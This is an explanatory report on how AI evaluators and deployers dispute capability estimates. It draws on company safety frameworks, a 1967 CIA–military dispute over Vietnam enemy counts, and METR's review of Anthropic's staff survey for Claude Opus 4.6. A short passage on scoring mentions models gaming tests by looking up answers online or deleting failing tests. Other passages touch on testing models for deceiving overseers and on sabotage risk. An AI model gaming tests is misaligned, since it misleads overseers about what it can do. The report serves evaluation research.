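# How AI evaluators and deployers settle disagreements over capability estimates

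## What is estimated, who disagrees, and why it matters

A capability estimate is a stated figure or judgment of what an AI model can do, together with its uncertainty. It may be a number, such as the share of programming problems a model solves, or a verdict in words, such as that a model would give a beginner little help in making a biological weapon. AI companies use these estimates to decide whether to release a model, limit who may use it, or withdraw it. Governments and customers rely on them too.

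Disputes over such estimates are usually between an evaluator and a deployer. An evaluator is a person or organization that measures what a model can do, or judges someone else's claim about it, and may work inside or outside the company that built the model. A deployer is whoever decides to release or use the model and gains from doing so, often the company that built it.

If a capability estimate is too low, a company may release a dangerous model without protections. If it is too high, the company holds back something useful and pays for unnecessary protections. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and outsiders need well-documented results to avoid both too much and too little caution. They add that a company often cannot reverse a decision to let anyone download a model.

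One common estimate is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A 50% horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need far less time.

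### How an estimate becomes a duty

A safety framework is a company's published rules linking capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which those rules, or a law, require more safeguards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Only seven said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities when testing it. Magic and xAI set thresholds but, by METR's count, made no such commitment. This matters because testers who make little effort to bring out a model's abilities can get a result below the threshold for almost any model.

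Evaluators test the model, somebody compares the results with the threshold, and the company applies any safeguards the threshold calls for before deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* names two thresholds. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at "Critical" could open unprecedented new ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at Critical it must have safeguards in place even during development. In September 2026 OpenAI gave a model, Astra, the Critical rating for the first time, which meant it required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person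 guiding each step.

Most of the difficulty lies in comparing test results with a threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to "meaningful" help for novices. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. No test measures meaningful help directly, so somebody has to judge what score would be enough. Putting numbers in the threshold doesn't remove the need for judgment. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI progress to run at double the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions. Nobody can observe the rate without those contributions, so somebody has to estimate it.

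A rule-out is a finding that a model has *not* reached a threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes ways of getting one that take different amounts of effort. The easiest is to compare the model with an older one. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than one the company already considers safe, evaluators can finish within days. If it does better, they can look for a bottleneck, a skill that an attacker would need and the model cannot supply, such as practical laboratory technique. That takes from a few days to a couple of weeks when a model is near a threshold, and longer if something worrying turns up. Simulating the threat takes the most effort. Evaluators give novices a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, let some of them use the model, and measure how much more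 often those novices succeed than the rest.

The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. The promises differ in strength. Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. Its promises include a risk report, which is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. In some circumstances the report goes to external review, in which an outside body publishes its judgment of a company's risk report or evaluation.

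### The parties

Internal evaluators do most of the testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers of the strongest models keep these evaluators on separate teams from the people who build the models, and some also separate the people who test from the people who decide. This is meant to let testers reach a conclusion without the pressure of a project deadline, though they still work for the company that wants to release the model.

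There are few outside evaluators. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Epoch AI tracks progress across the field and runs difficult mathematics tests. ARC Prize maintains the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, which are meant to be easy for humans and hard for machines. An outside evaluator may repeat a company's tests, use its own methods, or provide expertise the company lacks. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that there are no technical standards for this work, which makes results from different assessors hard to compare.

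Some governments have their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group founded in November 2024 that has published guidance on testing. Customers also have to decide what to trust a model with, and their needs differ. The network's *Best Practice* gives the example of a hiring tool. One firm may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones, so the same error rates could suit one firm and not the other.

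The EU's AI Act defines "deployer" more narrowly than this report does, as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. It calls a company that develops a system and puts it on the market a "provider". A bank that buys a model to screen loan applications is a deployer in both senses. OpenAI, when it releases a model to the public, is a deployer only in the broader sense used here to cover the report's cases.

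### Four sources of honest disagreement

Evaluators and deployers can disagree in good faith. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

**What is counted.** In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for the industry, with limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. As the basis for those limits the company favours perplexity, in combination with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

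perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ )

Here N is the number of pieces and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Some developers watch perplexity during training for early signs of a jump in ability. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. So a model could become much better at hard problems while its perplexity stayed the same. Evaluators would then disagree about whether it had improved, depending on whether they measured prediction or counted solved problems.

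**Elicitation** is the effort made to bring out a model's best performance in a test. Much of it goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. If a model's safeguards make it refuse most questions on a biology test, the low score reflects the refusals, and an attacker who got round the safeguards might get much more out of the model. An evaluator can also tune the prompts so closely to the test questions that they work on little else. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70–80% of the questions and reporting the score only on the rest, which nobody looked at during tuning. Evaluators and deployers can still disagree about which harness to use. A deployer can object that no ordinary customer would run the model in such an elaborate setup, and an evaluator can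 answer that a determined attacker would.

Capability estimates for the same model can differ depending on how the results are scored. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its average score is 30%. If it gets five tries and needs only one success to pass, its chance of passing is 83%, because the chance of failing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If it must succeed on at least three of the five, the chance is 16%. All three figures are correct. The 83% is closer to what matters if an attacker can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked, while the 30% is more relevant to a customer who has to rely on the first answer.

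Cheating makes scoring harder still. Models sometimes search for the answers online, or delete a test that their program is failing. The evaluator can count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or throw it out, and each choice gives a different estimate. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which the evaluator may not know.

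Evaluators often measure hacking ability with "capture the flag" contests, in which the model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The Frontier Model Forum asks whether these exercises test real offensive ability or merely skill at puzzles. A high score may overstate the danger because the organisers guarantee that a way in exists.

Simulated threats are more realistic but have the same problem. In a biological study, the organisers supply a goal, a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find. On the other hand, a null result may only mean that the study had too few participants to detect an effect. The Forum acknowledges there is no consensus on how to turn even the most realistic simulation into a figure for real-world risk. This looks like the hardest of the four sources of disagreement to remove, because more testing of the same kind would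 not reduce it.

### What each side stands to gain

McCaslin and colleagues describe in-house and external evaluators working under intense time pressure because companies produce their reports on aggressive commercial schedules. Safeguards cost money. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. A company that expects such costs when a model crosses a threshold has a reason to hope the model hasn't crossed it.

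Developers also have to consider their rivals. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says this has not yet happened. A company can use the argument to justify a release it wanted anyway, but the competitive pressure is real. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026 to work on safety, and InfoCom reports that the company complained of being at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

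Deployers can benefit from either a low or a high capability estimate, depending on the test. A low estimate of danger speeds up a release, while a high score on a general test helps sell the product, and the same underlying ability may drive both results. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of both kinds of slant. Some companies have published danger tests only for models with the safeguards switched on, which makes the models look safer than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. On general benchmarks, some have tried several variants of a model to fit a particular test, or compared their own model with a rival's outdated scores. The paper's examples of deception, such as Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests, come from other industries. They show how commercial pressure can distort safety evidence, but they are not evidence that an AI company has done the same.

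Evaluators have interests of their own. An outside evaluator needs money, computing power and access to the model. The developer decides when to grant access and how much, and the international network's guidance assumes that many evaluators will be short of money and computing power. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a motive to be gentle, but it also has a motive to be harsh, because an alarming finding brings attention and perhaps funding. It is hard to say in general which motive is stronger.

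An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access to its internal systems, and so sees more than a visitor would but depends more on the company's goodwill. Many access arrangements also involve publication review, a company's contractual right to read, redact or block an evaluator's report before it appears. Some of this review is legitimate, because details of a dangerous test may help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company give such details to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the report. They also want companies to describe any notable disagreement over what the results mean, which would let readers see disputes that companies might otherwise not disclose.

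### Five questions to ask of a dispute

The first dispute below is from the Vietnam War, and the rest involve AI companies between 2024 and 2026. The same five questions apply to all of them.

1. *What was being estimated?* The two sides sometimes turn out to be measuring different things under one name.
2. *Who favoured which value?* A deployer may want a high figure in one dispute and a low one in the next.
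3. *What pressed on the figure?* This covers deadlines, money, rivals and access, as well as real gaps in the evidence.
4. *How did the dispute end?* Someone may have produced new data, or one side may have had the authority to decide, or the release date may simply have arrived.
5. *Did the estimate change, or only the decision?* A company unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can apply the stronger safeguards anyway, release the model to a limited group and go on testing. The decision is then made, and the two sides may still disagree about what the model can do.

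## Counting the enemy in Vietnam: the CIA and the military command, 1967

In 1967 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the American military command in Vietnam (MACV) disagreed about how many people were fighting for the communist side in South Vietnam. MACV counted just under 300,000, while many CIA analysts thought the number was nearer 500,000. Historians call this the order-of-battle dispute, after the military term for such a count.

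The dispute belongs here because public documents show the pressure on the figure. The American government has declassified the final estimate and many of the cables, and the State Department covers the dispute in its documentary history of the war. A libel trial in the 1980s revealed much more. Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* recounts the episode almost day by day. Ford, a former CIA officer writing for the agency's own history series, sides with its analysts but is also hard on its managers.

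The CIA's analysts acted as evaluators, judging a claim about enemy strength. MACV was closer to a deployer, since it used the figure to run the war and to show that the war was going well. It also produced the figure, so it was assessing its own performance.

The number of enemy troops mattered because the American strategy was attrition, which meant destroying enemy forces faster than the enemy could replace them. In mid-1967 MACV's staff predicted that American forces would soon reach this "crossover". According to *CBS and the Defendants Battle Back*, an account of the trial, George Allen, the CIA's second-ranking official on Vietnam, later testified that a commander in such a war needs to know how many troops he faces to tell whether he is winning.

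### What Sam Adams found

In early 1966, the CIA analyst Sam Adams began studying the manpower of the Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents in South Vietnam. Regular units, including those sent from North Vietnam, were fairly easy to count. The irregulars were harder. The term loosely covered village guerrillas and the part-time militia who guarded the hamlets.

MACV's figure for the irregulars was old. Adams wrote in a CIA memorandum for the record, *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967), that MACV had put them at 100,000 in early 1962 and that American intelligence did no further research on their number until September 1966. Allen, whose team had produced the 1962 number, called it a "guesstimate".

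American troops began capturing large numbers of enemy documents in the second half of 1965, and Adams read them. In September 1966 he wrote a working paper proposing that MACV at least double its count of irregulars. A longer study at the end of that year put the irregulars at 250,000 to 300,000 and had 83 footnotes, most of them citing captured documents. The CIA never published it, saying that MACV was about to publish its own study. In January 1967 an informal CIA study combined the documents with population statistics and arrived at 304,000. Soon afterwards translators released a captured document that gave the Viet Cong's own figure for early 1966 as 330,000.

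By December 1966 Adams believed that the enemy numbered 600,000. Few of his colleagues went that high, but Ford shows that he was less isolated than he later claimed. George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, advised in January 1967 that MACV's total "should be raised, perhaps doubled". In May the CIA told the State Department that the total was probably around 500,000. The Office of National Estimates, which wrote the agency's formal estimates, rejected Adams's highest totals but agreed that the irregulars had probably reached 250,000 to 300,000.

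Adams discussed some weaknesses of captured records, such as the possibility that local officials might have inflated their returns to impress their superiors. He thought the records essentially honest, and he checked the lower figures for guerrillas against the number of people the Viet Cong controlled. Captured documents gave 170,000 to 180,000 guerrillas in early 1966, so the draft estimate of 70,000 to 90,000 for late 1967 implied that the force had shrunk by roughly half. But according to South Vietnamese government figures, the population under Viet Cong control had fallen by only 31% over about the same period. A disproportionate share of those who left were children and old people, whom the Viet Cong did not normally recruit.

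This makes a drop by half look doubtful, though it doesn't prove the higher number, because guerrillas also died in battle or moved up into regular units. Adams wanted the top of the range raised to at least 120,000.

### The command's ceiling

In May 1967 MACV's total for enemy strength was 292,000. Its figure for irregulars was 112,760, which the CIA's Saigon station described that autumn as "ridiculous" and unchanged for over a year and a half. It is hard to believe that a real count would stay the same to the last ten for that long during a war. MACV relied heavily on South Vietnamese sources, captured documents of low classification and prisoner interrogations. Unlike the CIA, it made little use of intercepted radio messages, although these would have helped less with the irregulars, who seldom used radio.

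Some of MACV's own intelligence officers thought the official total was too low. An unpublished MACV study that came to light in February 1967 pointed to 198,000 irregulars. In May, General Joseph McChristian, intelligence chief to MACV's commander, General William Westmoreland, forwarded a new estimate with many more guerrillas and militia. Historian Edwin Moïse's annotated bibliography of the dispute lists this estimate among the trial documents. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, told Allen in July that he personally agreed with the CIA's figure of 500,000. By Allen's account, he added, "our hands are tied; this is a command position".

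Analysts in the two organizations were therefore closer to each other than either group was to MACV's official total. More research could not have settled the dispute as long as officers who accepted the research had orders to keep the total under 300,000.

### Three conferences

In January 1967 General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that contradictory statistics about the enemy were circulating. In February, at the first of three conferences that year, representatives of the CIA, MACV and other military agencies met in Honolulu to agree on definitions and methods. Jake Blood thinks the two sides had nearly reached agreement, and that the conflict began after General Phillip Davidson replaced McChristian as head of MACV intelligence later that year. Ford, however, writes that MACV accepted new procedures in Honolulu but kept its old numbers.

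In April Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, asked the CIA for its own regular assessments, an extraordinary request to make of a civilian agency. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, had to get the agencies to agree on one figure for a formal Special National Intelligence Estimate. In June he told them that their dispute was "the most important disagreement about the war" and that they had to settle it. An interim estimate, *SNIE 14.3 1 67*, came out that summer without any figures for guerrillas, militia or political cadres, because the agencies were still working on them.

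The second conference took place in August at CIA headquarters in Langley, Virginia. According to a later CIA summary, the Washington agencies proposed higher figures in several categories and MACV replied with lower ones. On 20 August General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, warned in a cable that counting two militia groups, the self-defence and secret self-defence forces, would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. The press had been given a figure of about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months," Abrams wrote, and he expected reporters to draw a gloomy and mistaken conclusion from the increase. He wanted the militia figures left out of the estimate.

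In September Carver took a team from Washington to Saigon, where MACV's officers refused to accept any total above 298,000. On 10 September he cabled Helms that Westmoreland had in effect ordered a ceiling of 300,000, with encouragement from Robert Komer, the head of the American pacification programme. The next day Komer lectured Carver for an hour on the need to protect the image of progress. Carver reported that Komer opposed any figure for the irregulars because it "would produce a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". Davidson called MACV's figures a final offer. Allen later recalled that Komer told Carver over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point". Allen was relying on memory, but the cables from August and September give the same reasons.

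Carver then gave way, and on 14 September the parties agreed on a total of 249,000, with 85,000 political cadres listed separately and no number for the militia and similar irregulars. Adams, who was on the team, protested.

Accounts differ on whether Helms ordered Carver to compromise. Komer, Adams and Helms's biographer Thomas Powers all described a cable telling Carver to settle. Carver maintained that the compromise was his own idea, not an order from Helms. In 1992 Helms did not remember such a cable, but recalled that Carver already knew his view that the agencies had to agree and that it "didn't mean a damn what particular figures were agreed to". If so, Carver had little need of an order. His team was also divided, and William Hyland of the Office of National Estimates had told Adams that the particular numbers made little difference. Helms, meanwhile, was in a harder fight with the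 military and the White House over the CIA's view that bombing North Vietnam was not achieving much. Ford suspects that Helms did not want to use up the agency's influence on both disputes.

### The estimate, category by category

The agencies published Special National Intelligence Estimate 14.3-67, *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for Fighting in South Vietnam*, on 13 November 1967. An archive of declassified documents lists it under a muddled title, as the CIA's *Bomb Damage Inflicted on North Vietnam through Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967). The table compares the estimate's figures with MACV's and with those in a memorandum that Adams finished four days before the estimate was published. Adams wrote the memorandum in a personal capacity. The CIA's figure of 500,000 was an overall judgment.

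| Category | MACV, 1967 | Adams, November 1967 | Published estimate | Counted in the published total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular troops | – | Probably more than 118,000 | 118,000 | Yes |
| Administrative (supply and support) troops | – | Probably more than 40,000 | At least 35,000–40,000 | Yes |
| Guerrillas | 65,000 (September) | Upper limit of at least 120,000 | 70,000–90,000 | Yes |
| Self-defence militia | About 100,000 (September draft) | Saw no reason to omit MACV's figure | No current figure | No |
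| Secret self-defence militia | About 20,000 (September draft) | Saw no reason to omit MACV's figure | No current figure | No |
| "Assault Youth" (mainly supply work) | – | About 30,000, with civilian labourers | No current figure | No |
| Political cadres | 75,000–85,000 | At least 100,000 | "Hard core" of 75,000–85,000 | No |
| **Total** | About 299,000 (given to the press, August) | Over 500,000 | At least 223,000–248,000 | |

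A dash means that the military's figure for that category was not a separate point of dispute. Adams did not give a number for regular or administrative troops. With the estimate's numbers in those two rows, his column adds up to about 525,000, which fits his stated total of "something over half a million".

Abrams's cable shows most simply that leaving the militia out of the count closed the gap, without anyone having to find a new document or discredit an old one. He expected a total of 420,000 to 431,000 with the militia included. MACV's September draft put the two militia groups at about 120,000 people. Subtracting them leaves 300,000 to 311,000, almost exactly what the press had already heard.

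The same thing happened on a larger scale in the published estimate. Restoring the militia at MACV's own figure and adding the political cadres raises the total from 223,000–248,000 to 418,000–453,000. This closes about two-thirds of the gap between the published total and Adams's. The rest of the gap, roughly 70,000 to 110,000 people, came from disagreement over the evidence on how many guerrillas had survived, how far the political organization extended, and whether anyone could estimate the size of the Assault Youth. Adams thought that captured rosters provided enough evidence to work from and that research was lacking.

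Analysts had discovered more enemies than they knew of before, yet the official total went down. In the body of the CIA document, the drafters admitted that they had previously underestimated every element except the regular forces, and wrote that the higher figures for the underestimated elements came from better information, not real growth. But they did not recalculate earlier years. The previous year's estimate had been 285,000 to 305,000. Although the new one carried a warning that the categories had changed, a reader who compared the two totals would have seen a steep decline.

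The layout made this worse. The conclusions at the front gave numbers only for regular troops and guerrillas, which Ford adds up to 208,000 at most. Including the administrative troops, who appear in the body of the document, brings the top of the range to 248,000, within a thousand of the figure agreed in Saigon. Ford omits them and therefore thinks the estimate came out well below that figure. He is right, however, that the warnings deep in the text could not influence readers as much as the numbers at the front.

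Adams complained that the draft concealed more than it revealed, because its drafters relied on disclaimers and refused to add up their own figures. He found that the omission also affected other calculations. A table of the enemy's daily supply needs covered only regular and administrative troops, leaving out the food that guerrillas and full-time political workers needed. His CIA memorandum did not change the total. Abbot Smith, who headed the Office of National Estimates, told him that the drafters had had no choice once Helms accepted the military's figure.

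MACV then announced, over objections from CIA officers, that enemy strength had dropped from 285,000 to 242,000. On 21 November Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy was certainly losing. The agencies had agreed on the published figure, but most CIA analysts working on Vietnam still believed the higher total. In December a CIA study again stressed the importance of the self-defence forces.

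### MACV's case for leaving the militia out

There were good reasons not to add the militia to the regular troops. According to the published CIA estimate, the self-defence forces included people of all ages and many women. They were mostly unarmed and only partly trained, and they served part-time in their home areas. A total that counts an elderly villager digging bunkers the same as a trained infantryman tells a commander little about how large an attack to expect. The drafters warned that any grand total would be misleading for this reason. Information on the militia was also poor. Some documents suggested there were about 150,000 self-defence members in early 1966, but nobody knew how many had since died or joined the guerrillas.

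Some people at the CIA found this persuasive. R. Jack Smith, who ran its analytical directorate, later defended the compromise as "a highly enlightened formulation". He thought it would have been intellectually dishonest to insist on a higher total that came from "spongy" evidence and a complicated method.

But the militia did fight. The same estimate records that they inflicted casualties on allied troops. More awkwardly for MACV, the CIA document states that some of their members were included in the enemy's recorded military losses. Counting militia as losses when they die but leaving them out of enemy strength is a serious flaw in a war of attrition, because it makes the enemy appear closer to exhaustion than he is.

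Listing the militia on a separate line in the table would have answered the objection about mixing unlike forces. The agencies did roughly that for the political cadres, and MACV already had draft figures for the militia. Adams could see no analytical reason for omitting them and attributed the omission to "political reasons". Abrams and Komer had objected to publishing any militia figure, under any heading. The disagreement over definitions was genuine, but it doesn't explain why MACV refused to print a number that its own staff had produced.

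### Tet, the revisions and the lawsuit

On 30 January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked across South Vietnam. In two days they struck 39 of the 44 provincial capitals and fought their way into the grounds of the American embassy in Saigon. Local and irregular forces played a large part.

The offensive did not prove that the CIA's analysts had counted the enemy correctly. Carver argued instead that the figures agreed in Saigon had been about right, since the communists could not follow up their assault. The surprise also had causes other than the count. In November and December, the CIA's Saigon station had sent warnings of a nationwide offensive, but Carver told the White House that the December warning rested on questionable assumptions. Analysts at headquarters expected the communists to keep fighting a long war of attrition, and a larger total would not have helped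 them predict when the attack would come.

Tet reopened the argument about enemy numbers. On 15 February Carver's office told Helms that MACV's bookkeeping had a built-in bias towards underestimating the enemy. A month later the CIA memorandum *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* (1968) attributed a "consistent understatement" of enemy strength to long-standing methods. American intelligence then raised its totals towards the CIA's figures. MACV kept resisting, and in May Westmoreland was still arguing against counting the self-defence militia. That month Adams filed a formal complaint with the CIA's inspector general about the conduct of intelligence research on the war. According to a later CIA account, he eventually charged that officials had deliberately fabricated estimates.

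The public had first learned of the dispute on 19 March 1968, when Neil Sheehan of the *New York Times* reported on documents that Daniel Ellsberg had leaked to him. Adams told his story in *Harper's* magazine in 1975, and a congressional committee held hearings that year. In January 1982 CBS broadcast *The Uncounted Enemy*, a documentary based largely on his charges. It added the claim that MACV had understated the flow of North Vietnamese troops into the South for about five months before Tet. Westmoreland sued CBS and Adams for libel.

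At the trial, in late 1984 and early 1985, McChristian and Hawkins testified that the 300,000 ceiling had been political and that the true number was almost certainly much higher. By then, Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended MACV's figures in Saigon, had privately told Allen that "of course" he had not believed them. Westmoreland dropped the case before the jury reached a verdict, so no court ruled on whether MACV had falsified the count.

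Moïse thinks CBS proved its central point, that superiors had pressured intelligence officers to compile estimates they did not believe. He faults the programme for giving little time to witnesses who denied this, and for letting viewers think that President Lyndon Johnson had been kept in the dark. The documents support the second criticism. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, had warned him in writing that the press might seize on the earlier underestimate, so Johnson knew at least that there was a problem with the numbers. The cables from Saigon are mostly about keeping a higher total from the press and the public.

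Historians still disagree about how much of the dispute was a matter of definition. James Wirtz argued in 1991 that the two organizations simply had different ideas of who counted as an enemy combatant. He also suggested that, given how the Tet Offensive went, MACV's figures for combat forces may even have been too high. Moïse, whose own book on the dispute, *The Myths of Tet* (2017), gives him a stake in the argument, calls the first claim a misunderstanding and the second "preposterous". The cables support Moïse on the first claim, because the men who wanted the militia left out cited the reaction of the press as a reason at the time. The second is harder to judge from the offensive alone, since the size of the attacks shows only how many people the communists committed, which may have been fewer than they had.

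## Claude Opus 4.6: a staff survey and METR's objection to it

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. Before the release it had to judge whether the model could replace the company's own junior researchers. Like MACV, Anthropic was assessing itself, and it wanted to release the model. Its automated tests no longer gave a useful answer, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that spring and agreed that the danger was very low, but did not think the survey had shown this.

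### A threshold the tests could no longer rule out

A model that does AI research could speed up the development of its successors so much that Anthropic's methods of assessing and reducing risk fail to keep up. Anthropic tracked this danger with a threshold called AI R&D-4. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports Opus 4.6's test results, a model reaches the threshold when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic must then protect the model against theft to a set standard, which it already applied to Opus 4.6. It must also argue in writing that it has reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level.

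Anthropic had built two sets of automated research tasks to show when a model could not do a junior researcher's job. Failing most of the tasks is strong evidence that a model can't do the job. A score above the threshold is much weaker evidence that it can, and only means that the model needs a closer look. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124 on one set, just above the threshold of 0.6. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604.

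Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks in the other set. One task was to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental harness, but only 190 times faster with the standard one. Anthropic took the gap as a sign that better tools might bring out abilities the model already had. The model still failed some tasks, including the hardest version of a forecasting problem. Its compiler for an unusual programming language passed 66% of the complex tests, below the 90% threshold. Even so, Anthropic judged that the evaluations no longer helped to rule anything out.

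The remaining evidence was the experience of people who used the model. Anthropic looked at how its own staff worked with Claude and found that Opus 4.6 had failed a significant number of real research tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. Anthropic gave more weight to its staff survey.

### The question and its lowest answer

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it. A yes meant the respondent put the chance above 50%. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR saw the questions before writing the review.

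The three-month window was sensible because people keep building better tools for a model after its release, and the code-speeding task had just shown how much a harness could matter.

Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time Anthropic also surveyed people from general research channels and infrastructure teams. Including them made the sample more representative, but people who seldom use a model are poorly placed to judge the most it can do. Some of the respondents' experience was also with versions earlier than the one Anthropic released.

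Anthropic set no pass mark for the survey in advance. It would broadly expect a model at the threshold to get many yeses, from most or all of Anthropic's research areas. The survey got five yeses out of 16, and without a pass mark nobody could have said beforehand whether that was too many.

### From five dissenters to none

Three respondents initially answered that replacement was likely within three months, and two answered that the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted all five, because several had given answers that were hard to reconcile, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help or reporting very little gain in their own productivity. Anthropic later wrote that each respondent had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card's summary gave the result as 0 of 16.

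The system card included the participants' first answers, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated the same month, omitted them and summarized the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

This was not accurate. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". If so, as may well be the case, that person's response can't be counted as a no. METR proposed reporting 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

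| | Under 50% | Likely within three months | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | – |
| After follow-up, as Anthropic reported them | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After follow-up, as METR counted them | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

METR grades its objections by how much they affect the conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change it, a significant one adds real uncertainty without overturning it, and a critical one probably would overturn it. METR rated the miscount significant. It rated as minor the risk report's omission of the word "modest" from the questionnaire's question about improvements to the software around the model. Staff who doubted that modest improvements would be enough may still have thought ambitious ones would be, so the risk report slightly overstated what they had said.

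Another minor issue was METR's concern that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than on a form. METR had only summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. The choice of whom to question seems more troubling. Anthropic had good grounds for questioning people whose answers were inconsistent, but it followed up on the answers that implied higher risk. Someone among the other eleven could also have misread the question, perhaps by picturing a more senior researcher. Errors that understated the risk would then have stayed in the count, while Anthropic corrected those that overstated it.

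The decision to release the model depended less on the survey than this might suggest. The system card calls the finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and says the margin is unclear. Anthropic therefore wrote a separate Sabotage Risk Report on the danger of the model undermining the company's work, which it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. It had promised to write one for any frontier model stronger than Opus 4.5, so that keeping its own rules would not depend on a subjective judgment of ability.

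The survey mattered more in the February risk report. Anthropic argued there that the model's limited ability was enough to settle the matter, and it covered automated research in five pages, compared with 45 on sabotage. It acknowledged that it would need a more comprehensive report if it became less confident that the model lacked the capability. If the staff had answered yes, Anthropic would therefore have had to make a much longer argument, though it might still have released the model.

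### How little a unanimous survey could show

Suppose that Anthropic had picked its 16 respondents at random from all its technical staff, and that every one of them had said no. If a share *p* of the whole staff would say yes, the chance of picking 16 people who all say no is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. To find the largest share that remains reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

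Even with no yes answers in the sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of staff who would say yes is about 17%. Leaving out the missing answer raises the bound only to 18%, while counting it as a yes raises it to about 26%. Using the first answers, which included five yeses, raises it to about 55%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 respondents, all answering no. None of these figures accounts for the fact that Anthropic did not choose its respondents at random.

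The bound also concerns only what employees think. If each of the 16 gave the model a 40% chance of being able to replace a junior researcher within three months, all of them would tick "unlikely" and the result would be 0 of 16. Asking 1,600 people with the same opinion would give 0 of 1,600. Yet a 40% chance is far from "very low", which is how the risk report rated the danger.

This explains why METR called the small sample a minor issue and the coarse answer options a significant one. More respondents would not have helped as long as the lowest option covered everything from 0 to 50%. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

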